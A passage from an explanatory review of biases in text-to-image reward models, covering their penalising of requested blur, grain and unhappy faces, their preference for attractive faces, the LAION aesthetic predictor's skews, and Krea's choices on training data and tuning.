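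A program that ignored the prompt and always chose the picture generated from the request for flaws would thus score between 89% and 94%, better than PickScore and GPT-5-Chat and about as good as CLIP-L. High accuracy on this test could come from understanding the request or from a bias toward blurry pictures.

Telling these apart requires the scores for the same pictures under the original captions, which Guo and colleagues report for HPSv2, HPSv3 and ImageReward. Under those captions, all three models gave the plain pictures higher average scores for each of the ten generators in the study, so ImageReward evidently does not generally favour blur. Yet when the prompt asked for flaws and the flawed picture fitted better, ImageReward scored that picture higher about three quarters of the time. An ordinary reward model can therefore learn a preference that reverses with the request, as the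 lo-fi example suggested, though HPSv3 scored the flawed picture higher in only about 40% of those pairs.

HPSv3's AUROC is below 0.5, whereas a model that merely ignored the prompt might be expected to score near 0.5. The likely explanation lies in the few pairs where the plain picture fitted the flawed prompt better, probably because the generator had cleaned up the picture it was supposed to spoil. The accuracy and F1 figures imply that HPSv3 scored the picture meant to be flawed higher in at least seven out of ten of these pairs. It seems to give the better-looking picture a higher score, whichever prompt produced it. Because the AUROC figures depend heavily on these few pairs, they are less precise than three decimal places suggest.

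### Networks that never learned a taste

Reward models could fail this test because they cannot interpret the rewritten prompts, which are long and contain strange requests, such as for fragmented shapes and unfinished visual noise. CLIP and BLIP serve as controls because they can match pictures with captions but were not trained on votes about which pictures people like. Both have a higher AUROC than any of the reward models, so networks of this kind can recognise the requested flaws. Guo and colleagues conclude that the bias comes from preference training.

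The controls are informative about PickScore, MPS and the earlier HPS models, which started from CLIP, and about ImageReward, which started from BLIP. They are less informative about HPSv3, the worst performer, because it started from Qwen2-VL and the comparison includes no result for Qwen2-VL before preference training.

Networks without preference training can also fail when the right picture is unusual. *Prototypicality Bias Reveals Blindspots in Multimodal Evaluation Metrics* (Roy, Bhatia and Eger, 2026) pairs correct but unusual pictures with typical but incorrect ones. One prompt describes a pond scene with some animal and a single small branch behind it. The correct picture has a cockroach and one branch, while the other has a cat but gets the branch wrong. The majority of human raters chose the correct picture in 82% to 91% of cases, depending on the subject. CLIP scored the correct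 picture higher in only 25% to 32% of cases, and BLIP-2, a successor to BLIP, in 33% to 43%. PickScore and HPSv2 did about as badly as CLIP, while ImageReward reached 48% to 62%.

A model can therefore favor familiar pictures before it is trained on human preferences, and that training doesn't always make the bias worse. The two tests differ in how noticeable the requested feature is. A wrong number of branches is easy to overlook in a picture that otherwise looks right, whereas blur and noise change the whole image. For conspicuous flaws, preference training is still the best explanation of why models built on CLIP and BLIP do worse than the originals.

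### Unhappy faces

A bias against sad faces would mean that the problem extends beyond technical defects such as blur and noise. Guo and colleagues used Nano Banana, a Google image generator, to draw a happy picture and then edit it into sad, angry and fearful versions, aiming to leave everything else unchanged. The reward models received a prompt describing one of the negative emotions and had to score the matching picture above the happy one.

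| Model | Anger | Fear | Sadness |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP | 96% | 79% | 95% |
| HPSv2 | 70% | 64% | 88% |
| ImageReward | 55% | 49% | 77% |
| HPSv3 | 19% | 32% | 44% |

In an example on Guo and colleagues' conference poster, HPSv3 scored the happy face 14.6, the sad one 12.8, the angry one 11.4 and the fearful one 10.6.

The unhappy face was always the right answer, so a model that always rated unhappy faces higher would have had a perfect score. Every unhappy face also went through an extra round of editing, which can leave small faults that lower a quality score. Guo and colleagues could check for this by starting half of the sets from an unhappy face and editing it into a happy one. Without that check, the gap between BLIP and HPSv3 is good evidence that HPSv3 gives too little weight to the prompt, but weaker evidence that it penalizes sadness itself.

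### Photographs and paintings

A language model's description of a bad picture may not match anything a photographer would make, so Guo and colleagues also collected 2,928 real photographs whose unconventional qualities were artistic choices, such as painterly blur and ghostly horses. They compared each photograph with a substitute that lacked the effect. HPSv3 scored the substitutes 5.90 points higher overall. For photographs with analog degradation, the group closest to film grain, the difference was 13.2 points.

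These gaps are very large. Under the plain Bradley–Terry formula, a lead of 5.90 means that about 365 people prefer the clean picture for each one who prefers the photograph. A lead of 13.2 means about 540,000 to 1. (HPSv3 uses a variant that gives less extreme odds when its scores are uncertain.) Most people may well prefer the clean picture, but the second figure is doubtful as a forecast because photographers and their audiences choose the flawed look far more often than that.

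The results for paintings are harder to interpret. Guo and colleagues scored about 10,000 artworks from LAPIS, which covers many styles and genres. Some reward models ranked these artworks below images from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and DALL-E mini, early generators whose pictures now look crude. HPSv3 gave Edvard Munch's *The Scream* 5.23 and Henri Matisse's *Luxe, Calme et Volupté* 1.73, while pictures generated by Nano Banana from plain captions averaged 12.1, with a standard deviation of about 3.

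A low score for *The Scream* doesn't show that HPSv3 fails to match people's preferences. Much of the painting's standing comes from its history, which isn't in the image, and Guo and colleagues scored individual artworks like this one using captions that described only what the picture contains. Raters who had never heard of Munch might also prefer a glossy picture of a figure on a bridge. The reward models were also trained mainly on generated pictures, so they may score photographs of paintings inaccurately for reasons unrelated to taste.

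Guo and colleagues anticipate the last point. They argue that modern generators can imitate these styles, and that a generator tuned on low scores will learn to avoid them whatever the reason for the scores. This is a good argument about the consequences for generators, but we still don't know whether people shown the same pictures and captions would have voted differently.

### How the training data lost the dissenters

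The rules Ma and colleagues used to get reliable labels for HPSv3 help explain its extreme scores. They first had 20 professional artists judge 600 pairs of pictures, and the artists agreed 80% of the time. Prospective annotators then had to match the artists on at least 16 of 20 pairs from that set.

An applicant who agrees with the artists 80% of the time has about a 63% chance of passing such a test, and one who agrees 60% of the time has a 5% chance. The test excludes people with different taste as well as careless ones. Experts don't always agree with each other either. In *Visual Aesthetic Benchmark* (2026), where ten expert judges set the answers for each task, human experts identified both the best and the worst picture in 68.9% of tasks. The strongest AI system did so in 26.5%.

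Between 9 and 19 annotators then judged each pair, and Ma and colleagues trained on a pair only if its confidence score was at least 0.95. This score isn't simply the share of votes. In one example they publish, eight of nine annotators agreed and the score was 0.98.

Suppose the filter keeps a pair whenever at least eight of nine annotators agree, and each annotator has a 30% chance of preferring the grainy photograph. The clean photograph gets at least eight votes in 19.6% of such pairs, and the grainy one does in 0.04%. The filter therefore discards about four fifths of the pairs. In the rest, the clean photograph wins about 450 times as often as the grainy one, so a preference shared by 30% of annotators is almost absent from the training data.

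The confidence rule applied to about 652,000 of the 1.52 million training pairs. A separate filtering model had selected another 250,000 from the older HPSv2 data. The remaining 620,000 were random samples from the PickScore and ImageReward data, plus choices by Midjourney users, and could include minority votes. Ma and colleagues also added nearly 58,000 real photographs as examples of high quality. They kept only the top tenth of each category by an automatic aesthetic score, which probably excluded many photographs of the kind Guo and colleagues collected.

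HPSv3 can represent disagreement, since it estimates both an average score and a spread for each picture. But Ma and colleagues added the spread to account for annotators' hesitation and mistakes. They also report the higher agreement in their new data, 76.5% on average against 59.9% for the HPSv2 data, as an improvement in quality. That is reasonable if disagreement is mostly error, but some disagreement about grain is a matter of taste.

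Ma and colleagues asked HPSv3's annotators to weigh detail, artistry and beauty, and added the tip "do not only consider the text and image correlation". An annotator who followed this advice could vote for a sharp building when the prompt asked for a blurry one. HPSv3 may therefore be predicting its annotators' choices correctly even when it fails Guo and colleagues' test. Guo and colleagues concede something similar, writing that the models' behaviour reflects their objectives and isn't a technical failure.

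The test's labels record which picture fits the request, whether or not anyone in the study wanted the flawed one. A language model wrote the prompts by combining faults at random, while a real user might ask for the look of expired film or a cheap flash. The results therefore show only whether a reward model favours a flaw when the prompt requests it. To test whether the model predicts how much people like the flaw, researchers would have to show people both pictures with the prompt requesting the flaw and ask which one they would keep.

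### What reaches the finished picture

A biased score matters most if generators tuned on it stop producing what users ask for. Guo and colleagues gave the 300 flawed prompts to ten generators and counted how often the picture fitted the prompt better than the same generator's plain picture.

| Generator | Background | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Flux Dev | Starting point for DanceFlux and PrefFlux | 56.0% |
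| DanceFlux | Tuned on HPSv2.1 and CLIP scores | 36.3% |
| PrefFlux | Tuned to follow complex prompts | 59.7% |
| Flux Krea | Tuned from a rawer Flux model to one team's taste | 78.3% |
| SDXL | Base model | 71.7% |
| Playground 2.5 | SDXL family, strongly tuned for aesthetics | 58.0% |
| SD3.5M | Base model | 70.7% |
| SD3.5M-GenEval | Tuned to follow prompts | 72.3% |
| SD3.5M-PickScore | Tuned on PickScore | 68.7% |
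| Nano Banana | Google's closed model | 99.0% |

Two of the three aesthetically tuned models did significantly worse than their base models. DanceFlux succeeded on 109 prompts and Flux Dev on 168, a difference far too large to be chance, and Playground also did worse than SDXL. The third, SD3.5M-PickScore, succeeded on 206 prompts and its base model on 212, which is not a significant difference (p = 0.57). Tuning on human preferences therefore doesn't always make a generator significantly worse at such requests.

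After PickScore tuning, however, images generated from prompts requesting flaws scored 10.7 on HPSv3 against the original captions, up from 6.5. A separate model trained to grade individual qualities also rated them significantly higher. The success rate does not reflect this change because even a slight advantage for the flawed picture counts as a success. The tuned generator therefore probably still adds blur when asked, but less of it.

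DanceFlux, which was tuned on HPSv2.1, lost much more than SD3.5M-PickScore, which was tuned on PickScore. This fits the reward model results, where HPSv2.1 picked the right picture in 56.5% of pairs and PickScore in 85.1%. But this is only one comparison, and the two generators also differ in their starting model, in their tuning method and probably in how strongly their developers tuned them. The high figure for Flux Krea isn't a clean before-and-after result either, because Flux Krea didn't start from Flux Dev.

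Guo and colleagues also tested whether the tuned generators merely needed a better starting point. They took pictures in which Nano Banana had successfully drawn the requested flaws and had DanceFlux and Flux Krea redraw them, using the same prompts requesting flaws. DanceFlux raised the HPSv3 score by an average of 3.13 points and Flux Krea by 2.18. Both models cleaned up the pictures, DanceFlux more than Flux Krea.

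DanceFlux also did poorly at showing negative emotions. On a BLIP-based measure, from 0 to 1, of how well a picture shows the requested emotion, it scored 0.27 for anger, 0.33 for fear and 0.36 for sadness, but 0.61 for happiness. Flux Dev scored close to 0.5 on all four. When Guo and colleagues asked for pictures criticising war, pollution or censorship, DanceFlux tended to return something polished and even warm. HPSv3 scored DanceFlux's version higher than Flux Krea's in all 20 pairs. Guo and colleagues don't measure how critical the pictures are, because they argue that no score could do so objectively. Instead, they publish a large set for readers to judge.

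The Flux models retain some ability to draw flaws. Negative guidance, a technique that steers a generator away from listed qualities, could make them produce anti-aesthetic pictures, sometimes better ones than Nano Banana's. But it needed careful adjustment for each case, which is a lot of extra work for a user whose prompt already asks for a blurry picture.

### Is the majority's taste a sound default?

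Developers can defend this on the grounds that most people like polished pictures, so a generator that supplies them will please most users. The earlier arithmetic on the 70:30 split supports this argument for users who state no preference.

Guo and colleagues accept much of this. They agree that a mainstream taste exists statistically and that a system may reasonably follow it by default. But they argue that the system should depart from that default when a user explicitly asks for something else, because people increasingly use image generators as creative tools, and a tool should carry out its user's intention even if most other people would want a different result. They state on their project page that fidelity to the instruction should take priority over general aesthetic preference.

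The reply seems right for the requests in their experiments, and accepting it doesn't require rejecting majority rule. The 70% who prefer a clean photograph are a majority of people who made a plain request. Most people who ask for grain presumably want it, so even a developer who wants to please as many users as possible should follow the request.

One of the study's prompts describes a dimly lit street with a barely visible red bus, fading into the shadows and evoking loneliness. HPSv3 scored the plain picture 14.56 and the dark one 11.89. The request for darkness is clear enough there, but vaguer prompts are harder to judge. A user who asked only for "a lonely street" might want a murky picture or a beautifully composed one. Guo and colleagues' reply supports the default more strongly for such a prompt, because the user hasn't said how polished the result should be.

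Guo and colleagues also argue that the default changes what people want. Users who keep receiving glossy pictures may come to regard gloss as good, and their votes then help train the next reward model. This is possible, but the study didn't follow users over time. Guo and colleagues also suspect that developers exclude unconventional images partly to protect their reputations. The experiments contain no evidence about motives, and HPSv3's data rules suggest that developers may exclude these images for a more ordinary reason, because agreement between annotators makes labels look reliable.

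Among other remedies, Guo and colleagues want developers to let users control how strongly the general preference applies. That would help someone who finds every picture too smooth. But weakening the preference for polish only restores the underlying model's behavior. If that model renders film grain poorly, the user will still need a generator trained to render it well.

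## Attractive faces and image reward models

Guo and colleagues could not tell whether HPSv3's scores depart from people's preferences or reflect them, because nobody in their study voted on the pictures. In *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026) collected votes on a narrower subject, the preference for attractive faces. They looked for this preference in raters, reward models and generated images.

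Faces are a useful test because a rater judging image quality has no reason to mark a picture down for the looks of the person in it. An unattractive face isn't a defect in the photograph, and it isn't a deliberate imperfection either, because nobody chose it.

### Ranking photographs as AI images

The study kept the answers of 47 people recruited online. Each person ranked the faces in 20 sets of four and believed that AI had generated all of them, though two faces in each set were photographs of celebrities. Some participants ranked the faces by "image fidelity/quality" and the others by "aesthetic preference". They then rated each face from 0 to 100 for attractiveness, trustworthiness and familiarity.

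The main analysis used only the two photographs in each set, so differences between real and generated pictures couldn't affect it. Mannering and colleagues subtracted the attractiveness rating of the lower-ranked photograph from that of the higher-ranked one and averaged the differences for each participant. The averages tended to be above zero, meaning that more attractive faces ranked higher, under both the fidelity instruction (p = 0.0018) and the aesthetic one (p = 0.0006). They were larger under the aesthetic instruction, but the evidence for this difference is weaker (p = 0.028). Faces that participants found trustworthy also ranked higher, though less clearly, and familiar faces didn't.

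This result has two other possible explanations. Participants rated the faces after ranking them, so someone who had just put a face first may have called it attractive to be consistent. The photographs may also have differed in quality. None carried the dataset's "blurry" label, but the attractive celebrities may have had better lighting or better photographers, and raters told to judge fidelity would be right to reward that. A study could address both problems by having a second group rate attractiveness and by using photographs matched for lighting and focus.

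If the effect is real, whether it counts as a bias depends on what raters were asked. Choosing the attractive face is an honest answer to a question about aesthetic preference but a mistake when the question is about fidelity.

### A leaderboard built from the same votes

Public leaderboards for image generators turn users' votes into Elo ratings, a chess scale that amounts to the Bradley–Terry formula in different units. Mannering and colleagues simulated such a leaderboard with the votes from their study. From each set, they entered the less attractive photograph for one team and the more attractive generated face for the other. The photographs had an average attractiveness rating of 34.1, and the generated faces 67.9. After 10,000 simulated runs, the generated faces led by about 124 points, which corresponds to winning roughly 67% of comparisons.

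They also reversed the selection, comparing more attractive photographs (63.5) with less attractive generated faces (53.7). The photographs then led by about 12 points, which corresponds to a 52% win rate.

The attractiveness gap was 34 points in the first contest and only 10 in the second, so the two aren't mirror images. A straight line through the two results would put the generated faces about 19 points ahead at equal attractiveness. This crude estimate suggests that raters hardly penalised the generated faces, perhaps because they couldn't see much wrong with them. The simulation is therefore poor evidence that beauty outweighs visible defects. The 10,000 runs don't make the result more certain, because every run reshuffles votes from the same 47 people. Mannering and colleagues present the simulation as a sign that leaderboards are vulnerable, and don't claim to have measured distortion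 in an existing one.

### What raters are told to look for

If wording changes how much attractiveness counts, the instructions given to each reward model's raters matter. Pick-a-Pic, the dataset behind PickScore, has the simplest instructions. Users write a prompt, see two pictures and click the one they personally prefer, or mark a tie. Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023) wanted votes from the people who had written the prompts. One of their sample prompts asks for a photo of a bicycle with film grain, and the person who wrote it could vote for the grainier picture because they actually preferred it.

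For *Human Preference Score v2*, Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023) hired 57 contractors to build the Human Preference Dataset (HPD), which trained the HPS models from version 2 on. Fifty of them ranked images and seven checked the work. Annotators were told to rank images by "universal and personal aesthetic appeal", and to put beauty and fidelity ahead of the match to the prompt when these conflicted. In the training data, only one annotator ranked each group of four images, so we can't tell from the rankings whether a second person would have disagreed.

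Before generating any pictures, Wu and colleagues also had ChatGPT rewrite users' prompts to remove anything unrelated to the main content, such as resolution, sharpness, light and image quality. This was sensible because users often pile up style words that contradict each other. But the bicycle prompt would probably have lost its film grain, and annotators can't reward a picture for meeting a deleted request. Ma and colleagues kept these cleaned prompts when they extended the dataset for HPSv3, which may be one more reason for HPSv3's failures on requests for flawed pictures.

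The annotator instructions for *ImageReward* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) put the least weight on beauty. Annotators were told to judge the match to the prompt, fidelity and harmlessness. Fidelity meant that things had their proper form, such as two legs for Spider-Man and one horn for a unicorn. Annotators scored every picture from 1 to 7 before ranking it, and the system rejected rankings that contradicted the scores. Beauty still counted, because the top fidelity score was for "beautiful and coordinated pictures". Xu and colleagues also list departures from mainstream taste among the problems they wanted to fix.

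For HPSv3++, a 2026 successor to HPSv3, Ma and colleagues show annotators six pictures and have them pick the best and worst for following the prompt, then separately for aesthetic quality. Over-smoothed skin counts as an aesthetic failure. Separate judgments let a developer see that a grainy picture did well at following the prompt but poorly on aesthetic quality, which a single vote would hide.

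### Sixteen thousand edited faces

Mannering and colleagues tested the reward models on edited versions of 100 celebrity photographs from CelebA-HQ, a dataset that labels 40 attributes, including "attractive", "young" and "wearing hat". They used an image editor to strengthen or weaken one attribute at a time, making four edits per attribute for each photograph, or 16,000 pictures in total. They used the prompt "a photo of a face" for every model that needed one, then correlated the models' scores with the strength of each edit.

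| Model | Correlation with "attractive" edits | Attribute with the strongest correlation |
|---|---|---|
| HPSv2.1 | 0.68 | Attractive |
| PickScore | 0.64 | Attractive |
| HPSv3 | 0.52 | Attractive |
| MPS | 0.49 | Attractive, level with pointy nose |
| ImageReward | 0.30 | Narrow eyes (−0.39) |
| LAION aesthetic predictor | At most 0.31 either way | Blond hair (0.37) |
| CLIP | At most 0.27 either way | Heavy makeup (−0.33) |

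The last two rows are controls, which Mannering and colleagues describe as not trained on human preferences. CLIP is the more useful control because PickScore, MPS and HPSv2.1 all started from it, so their much stronger link with attractiveness probably came from preference training.

When the prompts were more detailed captions, written separately for each picture by a language model, the correlations generally fell, and ImageReward's disappeared. This fits the idea that ImageReward's instructions protected it, but five models are too few to establish that, and ImageReward also differs from the others in its starting network, annotators and prompts.

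Editing a face to make it more attractive may also make it look younger or smoother, or produce a cleaner picture. Mannering and colleagues therefore scored unedited photographs with HPSv3, the only preference model in the group whose training included many high-quality photographs. Its scores correlated with attractiveness at 0.35 in each of two datasets. Editing faults therefore can't fully explain the link between attractiveness and score, though attractiveness accounts for only about 12% of the variation in those scores.

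They also ran a LASSO regression, which drops predictors one by one as a penalty on them rises. "Attractive" stayed in the model until the penalty reached 0.63, while the next attributes, "wearing hat" and "oval face", dropped out at 0.25. That "attractive" lasted longest adds little, since the last predictor left is always the one with the largest simple correlation. The wide gap is more informative, because it means the other labels explained little of HPSv3's score beyond what attractiveness already explained.

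### Bias in the votes and bias from the model

A reward model can favour attractive faces because its raters did, or because training added to their preference. Suppose raters see pairs of equally good photographs and choose the more attractive face 60% of the time. A perfectly accurate Bradley–Terry model would score that face 0.41 higher than the other. If a trained model scores it 1.10 higher, it predicts that raters will choose it 75% of the time. The raters' preference then accounts for 0.41 of the difference, and training added the other 0.69.

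Only the second part is a prediction error. More votes, a larger network or better training could shrink it, and a test on fresh votes would reveal it. None of these would remove or reveal the first part, because the fresh votes contain it too. High accuracy therefore guarantees little here. PickScore, for example, predicted users' choices in 70.5% of cases, compared with the 68.0% that Kirstain and colleagues got from human judges who hadn't written the prompts. As a model improves on this measure, its predictions get closer to what users chose, including any weight they gave to a pretty face.

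Mannering and colleagues say that reward models inherit the bias toward attractive faces. Their evidence makes this likely, since people show the preference and most models trained on people's votes show it too. But it can't show how much of the models' preference is inherited, because the participants ranked different pictures from the ones in the audit and weren't the people whose votes trained the models. To measure this, researchers could have the reward models score the same pairs that people ranked, then compare the predicted win rates of attractive faces with the real ones.

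The same is true of film grain. If the clean photograph scores higher because raters prefer it, an accurate model will keep scoring it higher until developers change the raters or the question they ask them.

### Whose ratings trained the LAION predictor

The audit's other control, the LAION aesthetic predictor, is less clean than it looks. It also learned from people, who rated how much they liked pictures from 1 to 10 rather than comparing them in pairs. Developers have used it to choose training images for Stable Diffusion and other generators, and the photographs for HPSv3 were also selected with an aesthetic predictor, probably this one.

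*The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (Taylor, Agnew and colleagues, 2026) examines which images the predictor scores highly, using 6.5, a common threshold for high-quality images. In a collection of about 1.2 billion web images, those with captions mentioning women passed the threshold more often than chance would predict, and those with captions mentioning men or LGBTQ+ people passed less often. Realistic paintings also tended to score higher. The predictor gave at least 6.5 to 208 of 214 works by Édouard Cortès, a painter of Paris streets, but to only one of 762 by Pablo Picasso. None of 4,968 abstract paintings reached even 6.

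In the Metropolitan Museum's collection, 177 of 249,351 images passed, and none came from the departments of Islamic, Egyptian or African art. Much of that collection consists of photographs of objects such as pots and statues, and Taylor and colleagues note that the predictor favours flat, figurative art. The result therefore reflects both a cultural bias and a bias towards certain kinds of picture.

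The ratings came from a narrow group. About 60% of the training images came from an English-language photography contest site. Another 34% came from a project in which the 50 most active volunteers supplied 87.4% of the ratings. Eighteen people rated the remaining images. LAION's founder built the predictor alone and used his own taste to decide how to weight the three sets.

Two further distortions arose after people had voted. On the contest site, voters rated pictures against a theme, and entries on themes such as fear got lower scores on average. An excellent frightening photograph could therefore score below a fairly good sunset, although no voter had compared them. The predictor treats both scores as being on the same scale.

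The second is averaging. The researchers who collected the contest ratings found that photographs with divided votes often used technique in unconventional ways. They kept the full spread of votes for each photograph, but the predictor learned only the average, so it can give a photograph that divides voters the same score as a mediocre one.

### Asking for an unattractive face

A user might need an unattractive face to illustrate a story, or want people in a picture to look ordinary. Mannering and colleagues tested whether optimising against a reward model makes such images harder to produce. They gave three generators the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face" and used ReNO, which repeatedly adjusts the random noise a generator starts from to raise the reward model's score, without changing the generator itself. The reward model was HPSv2.1. A separate network, trained on people's attractiveness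 labels, rated the faces from 0 to 1.

Before optimisation, the generator PixArt-α followed the prompt, and its faces had an average attractiveness of 0.15. After 20 steps the average was 0.87. For SDXL-Turbo it rose from 0.49 to 0.69. The reward model, HPSv2.1, gave higher scores to the optimised pictures even though they fitted the prompt less well. In a smaller test with 300 faces, prompts for an attractive, an unattractive and an unspecified face all produced attractive faces after optimisation. According to an automatic classifier, 61 faces changed from male to female and three from female to male.

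The results were similar when the researchers tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on HPSv2.1 and a smaller face generator on PickScore. Over three rounds of training, the faces from both generators became more attractive, younger, and more often female.

The classifier and the attractiveness network make mistakes (the network agrees with the celebrity labels 81% of the time), but a rise from 0.15 to 0.87 is too large for those mistakes to explain. The source of the failure is less clear, because HPD's annotators prioritized beauty over matching the prompt and might also have chosen the attractive face.

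Commercial image models can draw ugly people, but they tend to draw them as older white men. For *Draw an Ugly Person*, Kwon, Yun and colleagues (2025) collected 624 images from ChatGPT, Grok, Midjourney and Gemini. They took 13 words that ChatGPT associated with ugliness, such as "arrogant", "bitter" and "asymmetrical", and asked for a person with each quality, a person with the opposite quality, and a person with the original quality "within the context of ugliness". Most of the people drawn with the original qualities looked white and male, whether or not the prompt mentioned ugliness. Mentioning it also made them older. For "arrogant", the number of young adults among 16 images fell from 11 to 3. Almost all the people drawn with the opposite qualities were young adults.

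Kwon and colleagues judged age, gender and ethnicity themselves. Most of their words describe bad character, so the images of sour old men may show villainy as much as ugliness. *Erasing 'Ugly' from the Internet* (Dinkar, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) prompted two open image models with physical descriptions as well, such as a wide nose. People who rated 1,200 of the pictures judged 74% of the faces to be in a younger age group, and prompts with negative traits produced more sexualised images. Neither study compared a model before and after preference tuning, so the patterns could equally come from the original training images.

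### Correcting the votes or the score

One possible remedy is to ask raters about fidelity instead of aesthetic preference, which reduced the effect of attractiveness in the user study but didn't remove it. Mannering and colleagues also propose having raters score several qualities before they rank, as ImageReward's raters did, and making them take more time. Participants who spent longer on the survey showed less bias, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

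The other remedy changes the score afterwards. If S is the original score and A the predicted attractiveness of the face, the corrected score is

Ŝ = S + β₀A + β₁

The two β values are chosen to make

‖S − Ŝ‖² + λ · I(A; Ŝ)

as small as possible. The first term keeps the new scores close to the old ones. The second is the mutual information between attractiveness and the new score, which is zero when knowing one tells you nothing about the other. In effect, the method subtracts points from attractive faces until attractiveness no longer helps to predict the score.

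Mannering and colleagues fitted the correction on 1,000 images from each of five generators and tested it on another 9,000 from each. Across four reward models, the correlations between attractiveness and score ranged from 0.07 to 0.35 before the correction and from −0.01 to 0.11 after it. The uncorrected correlations were far lower than those for the edited faces, where little except the edited attribute changed. In ordinary generated images, attractiveness is one of many influences on the score.

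If the votes a reward model learned from favoured attractive faces, the correction should make the model slightly worse at predicting them. A developer who chose between the two versions by accuracy would therefore tend to keep the uncorrected one. The correction also doesn't deal with requests for an unattractive face, because the researchers fitted and tested it only on prompts that don't mention attractiveness.

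This fix would also be wrong for film grain. Mannering and colleagues want the score to ignore attractiveness unless the prompt mentions it, which is reasonable because attractiveness has nothing to do with image quality. A score that ignored grain unless the prompt mentioned it would stop penalising the grainy photograph, but it would also fail the 70% of people who made a plain request and wanted a clean photograph.

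## Krea's image models and the choice to keep blur and grain

A developer who dislikes the images that pooled votes favor can choose whose votes to use. Krea, which sells tools for making images and video, tried this in July 2025 with FLUX.1 Krea, an image generator it built with the German lab Black Forest Labs. For Krea 2, released in May 2026, it also changed the model's training images and split the final reward into several parts.

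### The "AI look"

Krea wanted to avoid what it called the "AI look". *Pre-training and Post-training of image generation model* (2025), a summary of Krea's release post, lists the signs as overly smooth skin, shallow depth of field, bland composition, and oversaturated or too evenly bright colours. Krea blamed developers for chasing measurable skills, such as counting objects and rendering text, and for relying on the same few aesthetic scorers, including PickScore, ImageReward, HPSv2 and the LAION predictor. Many of these scorers build on CLIP networks that process pictures only at low resolution, so they are poor at ranking the output of newer generators. Krea also thought the scorers favour portraits of women, soft focus and bright pictures. Taylor and colleagues' audit of the LAION predictor supports the point about women.

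That list includes soft focus as something that raises scores. A portrait with a soft background can score very well even though most of the image is blurred, while a photograph of a running dog with motion blur in its legs may score badly. A developer trying to avoid the AI look might therefore want less background blur and more motion blur, and a single measure of blur would not help with either.

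### Tuning to one team's taste

In its release post, Krea imagines one user who loves high-fashion photography and another who likes minimalist drawings. It argues that either would be easy to satisfy alone, but a model tuned on both users' votes produces neither style strongly enough to please anyone. Krea limits this argument to matters of taste and accepts that more varied data helps with anatomy, lettering and following the prompt, which have right answers.

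Krea tuned the model to its own team's taste. LoraAI's *FLUX 1 Krea* explains that many open models had already been tuned too much to serve as a starting point, so Black Forest Labs supplied a raw one. The team trained it on pictures hand-picked to its own standards, then used a variant of preference tuning. Fewer than a million top-quality pictures were enough for a strong improvement. Krea describes the whole process as deliberate mode collapse. Pretraining covers as many styles as possible, and tuning narrows the output to the part the makers like best.

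The strength of the argument against averaging depends on how much users dislike the compromise. Suppose half of users rate fashion photography 10 and drawings 1, and the other half do the reverse. A model that commits to either style gets an average rating of 5.5, which is better than a compromise everyone rates 4 but worse than one everyone rates 6. Offering a model for each style and letting people choose gives everyone a 10 in both cases. The argument therefore supports having many opinionated models more than it supports any one of them. A single opinionated model helps a minority only if its makers share that minority's taste.

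The announcement Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.1 Krea [dev]* reports that people preferred the model to earlier open ones and liked it about as much as the lab's closed model, FLUX1.1 [pro]. If those tests pooled votes in the usual way, the Krea team's taste was popular. The model also succeeded often on Guo and colleagues' requests for flawed pictures, which is encouraging, though some of that success may come from the raw starting model.

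Krea then changed its stated goal. Black Forest Labs had advertised FLUX.1 Krea as "opinionated", but at the launch of Krea 2, Krea (2026) promised technology that feels "raw, flexible, unopinionated, and unconstrained". The company said the model could produce anything from "the grainiest film photography to the cleanest studio shot". This is harder to deliver, because the model has to match each user's taste instead of its makers'. Krea has since retired FLUX.1 Krea from its service, according to its release notes.

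### Which pictures the model learns from

Krea trained Krea 2 from scratch, so it could choose the pictures for pretraining. In the *Krea 2 Technical Report* (June 2026), Lee, Millon and colleagues argued that the usual aesthetic and quality scores are a biased way to make that choice. For example, a scorer may rate a blurry picture as poor even though photographers use motion blur and softness on purpose.

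Krea's team mainly removed duplicates, pictures that captioning models kept misdescribing, pictures too intricate for low resolution, AI-generated images, and pictures that led the model to produce unwanted features such as flat-colour backgrounds. They used quality and aesthetic scores only as the resolution rose, and then only to drop extremely poor pictures, not to make high-scoring ones appear more often.

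That restraint in filtering can matter more than the choice of scorer. Suppose 2% of a collection is grainy photographs, scores follow a bell curve, and the scorer rates grainy pictures one standard deviation lower on average than non-grainy ones. Dropping pictures that score more than two standard deviations below the non-grainy average removes about 2% of the non-grainy pictures and 16% of the grainy ones. Grainy pictures then make up 1.7% of the collection. With the same scorer, keeping only pictures that would rank in the top tenth of non-grainy ones cuts that share to 0.2%. Ma and colleagues used a top-tenth rule when they added real photographs to HPSv3's training data.

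Lee and colleagues also used Laplacian filters, which measure how abruptly brightness changes between neighbouring pixels, to remove pictures with extreme textures and noise. Heavy grain scores high on this measure and blur scores low, so the filter could still remove a very grainy photograph while keeping a blurry one.

The model can't learn much about fine grain from early, low-resolution training. Shrinking a photograph from 4,000 pixels wide to 256 averages about 240 pixels into one, which reduces pixel-sized random speckle to about a sixteenth of its strength. The model therefore has to learn grain mostly from the later, high-resolution stages, which are the ones where the quality scores apply.

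The generator's design also limits what a reward can achieve. Krea 2 generates images in a compressed form, which a network called an autoencoder turns into pixels. Lee and colleagues rejected one autoencoder with very high compression because it put a hard limit on fine detail. Film grain is among the finest and least predictable kinds of detail, and no reward could restore it if the autoencoder couldn't reproduce it.

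Lee and colleagues also defend keeping undesirable pictures in the training data, provided the captions are accurate, because a model that has learned what a bad picture looks like can avoid making one. It can also produce that look when a user asks for it. If a smeared photograph is captioned only "a dog in a park", the model learns that dogs are sometimes smeared. Adding "motion blur" to the caption teaches it what to draw when someone asks for motion blur. They gave the captioning model metadata such as camera settings where they had it.

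Before the final tuning, Krea's team grouped pictures by similarity and sampled them to preserve rare visual concepts. A vision-language model named the groups and flagged suspect ones, and after human review the team dropped several as low-quality or problematic. This is efficient but coarse, since the team would have to keep or drop a group of worn VHS stills as a whole. They also searched their captions for about five million concepts taken from Wikipedia and checked that none had vanished from the final sample. A similar search for terms such as "light leak" and "double exposure" could check whether visual flaws had vanished.

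### Comparisons made in house

Tuning began with a small, hand-picked set of attractive pictures, followed by two rounds of preference tuning. Lee and colleagues used a large set of synthetic comparisons for the first round and only human comparisons for the second. All the human votes came from people inside the company who knew the model's strengths, weaknesses and quirks.

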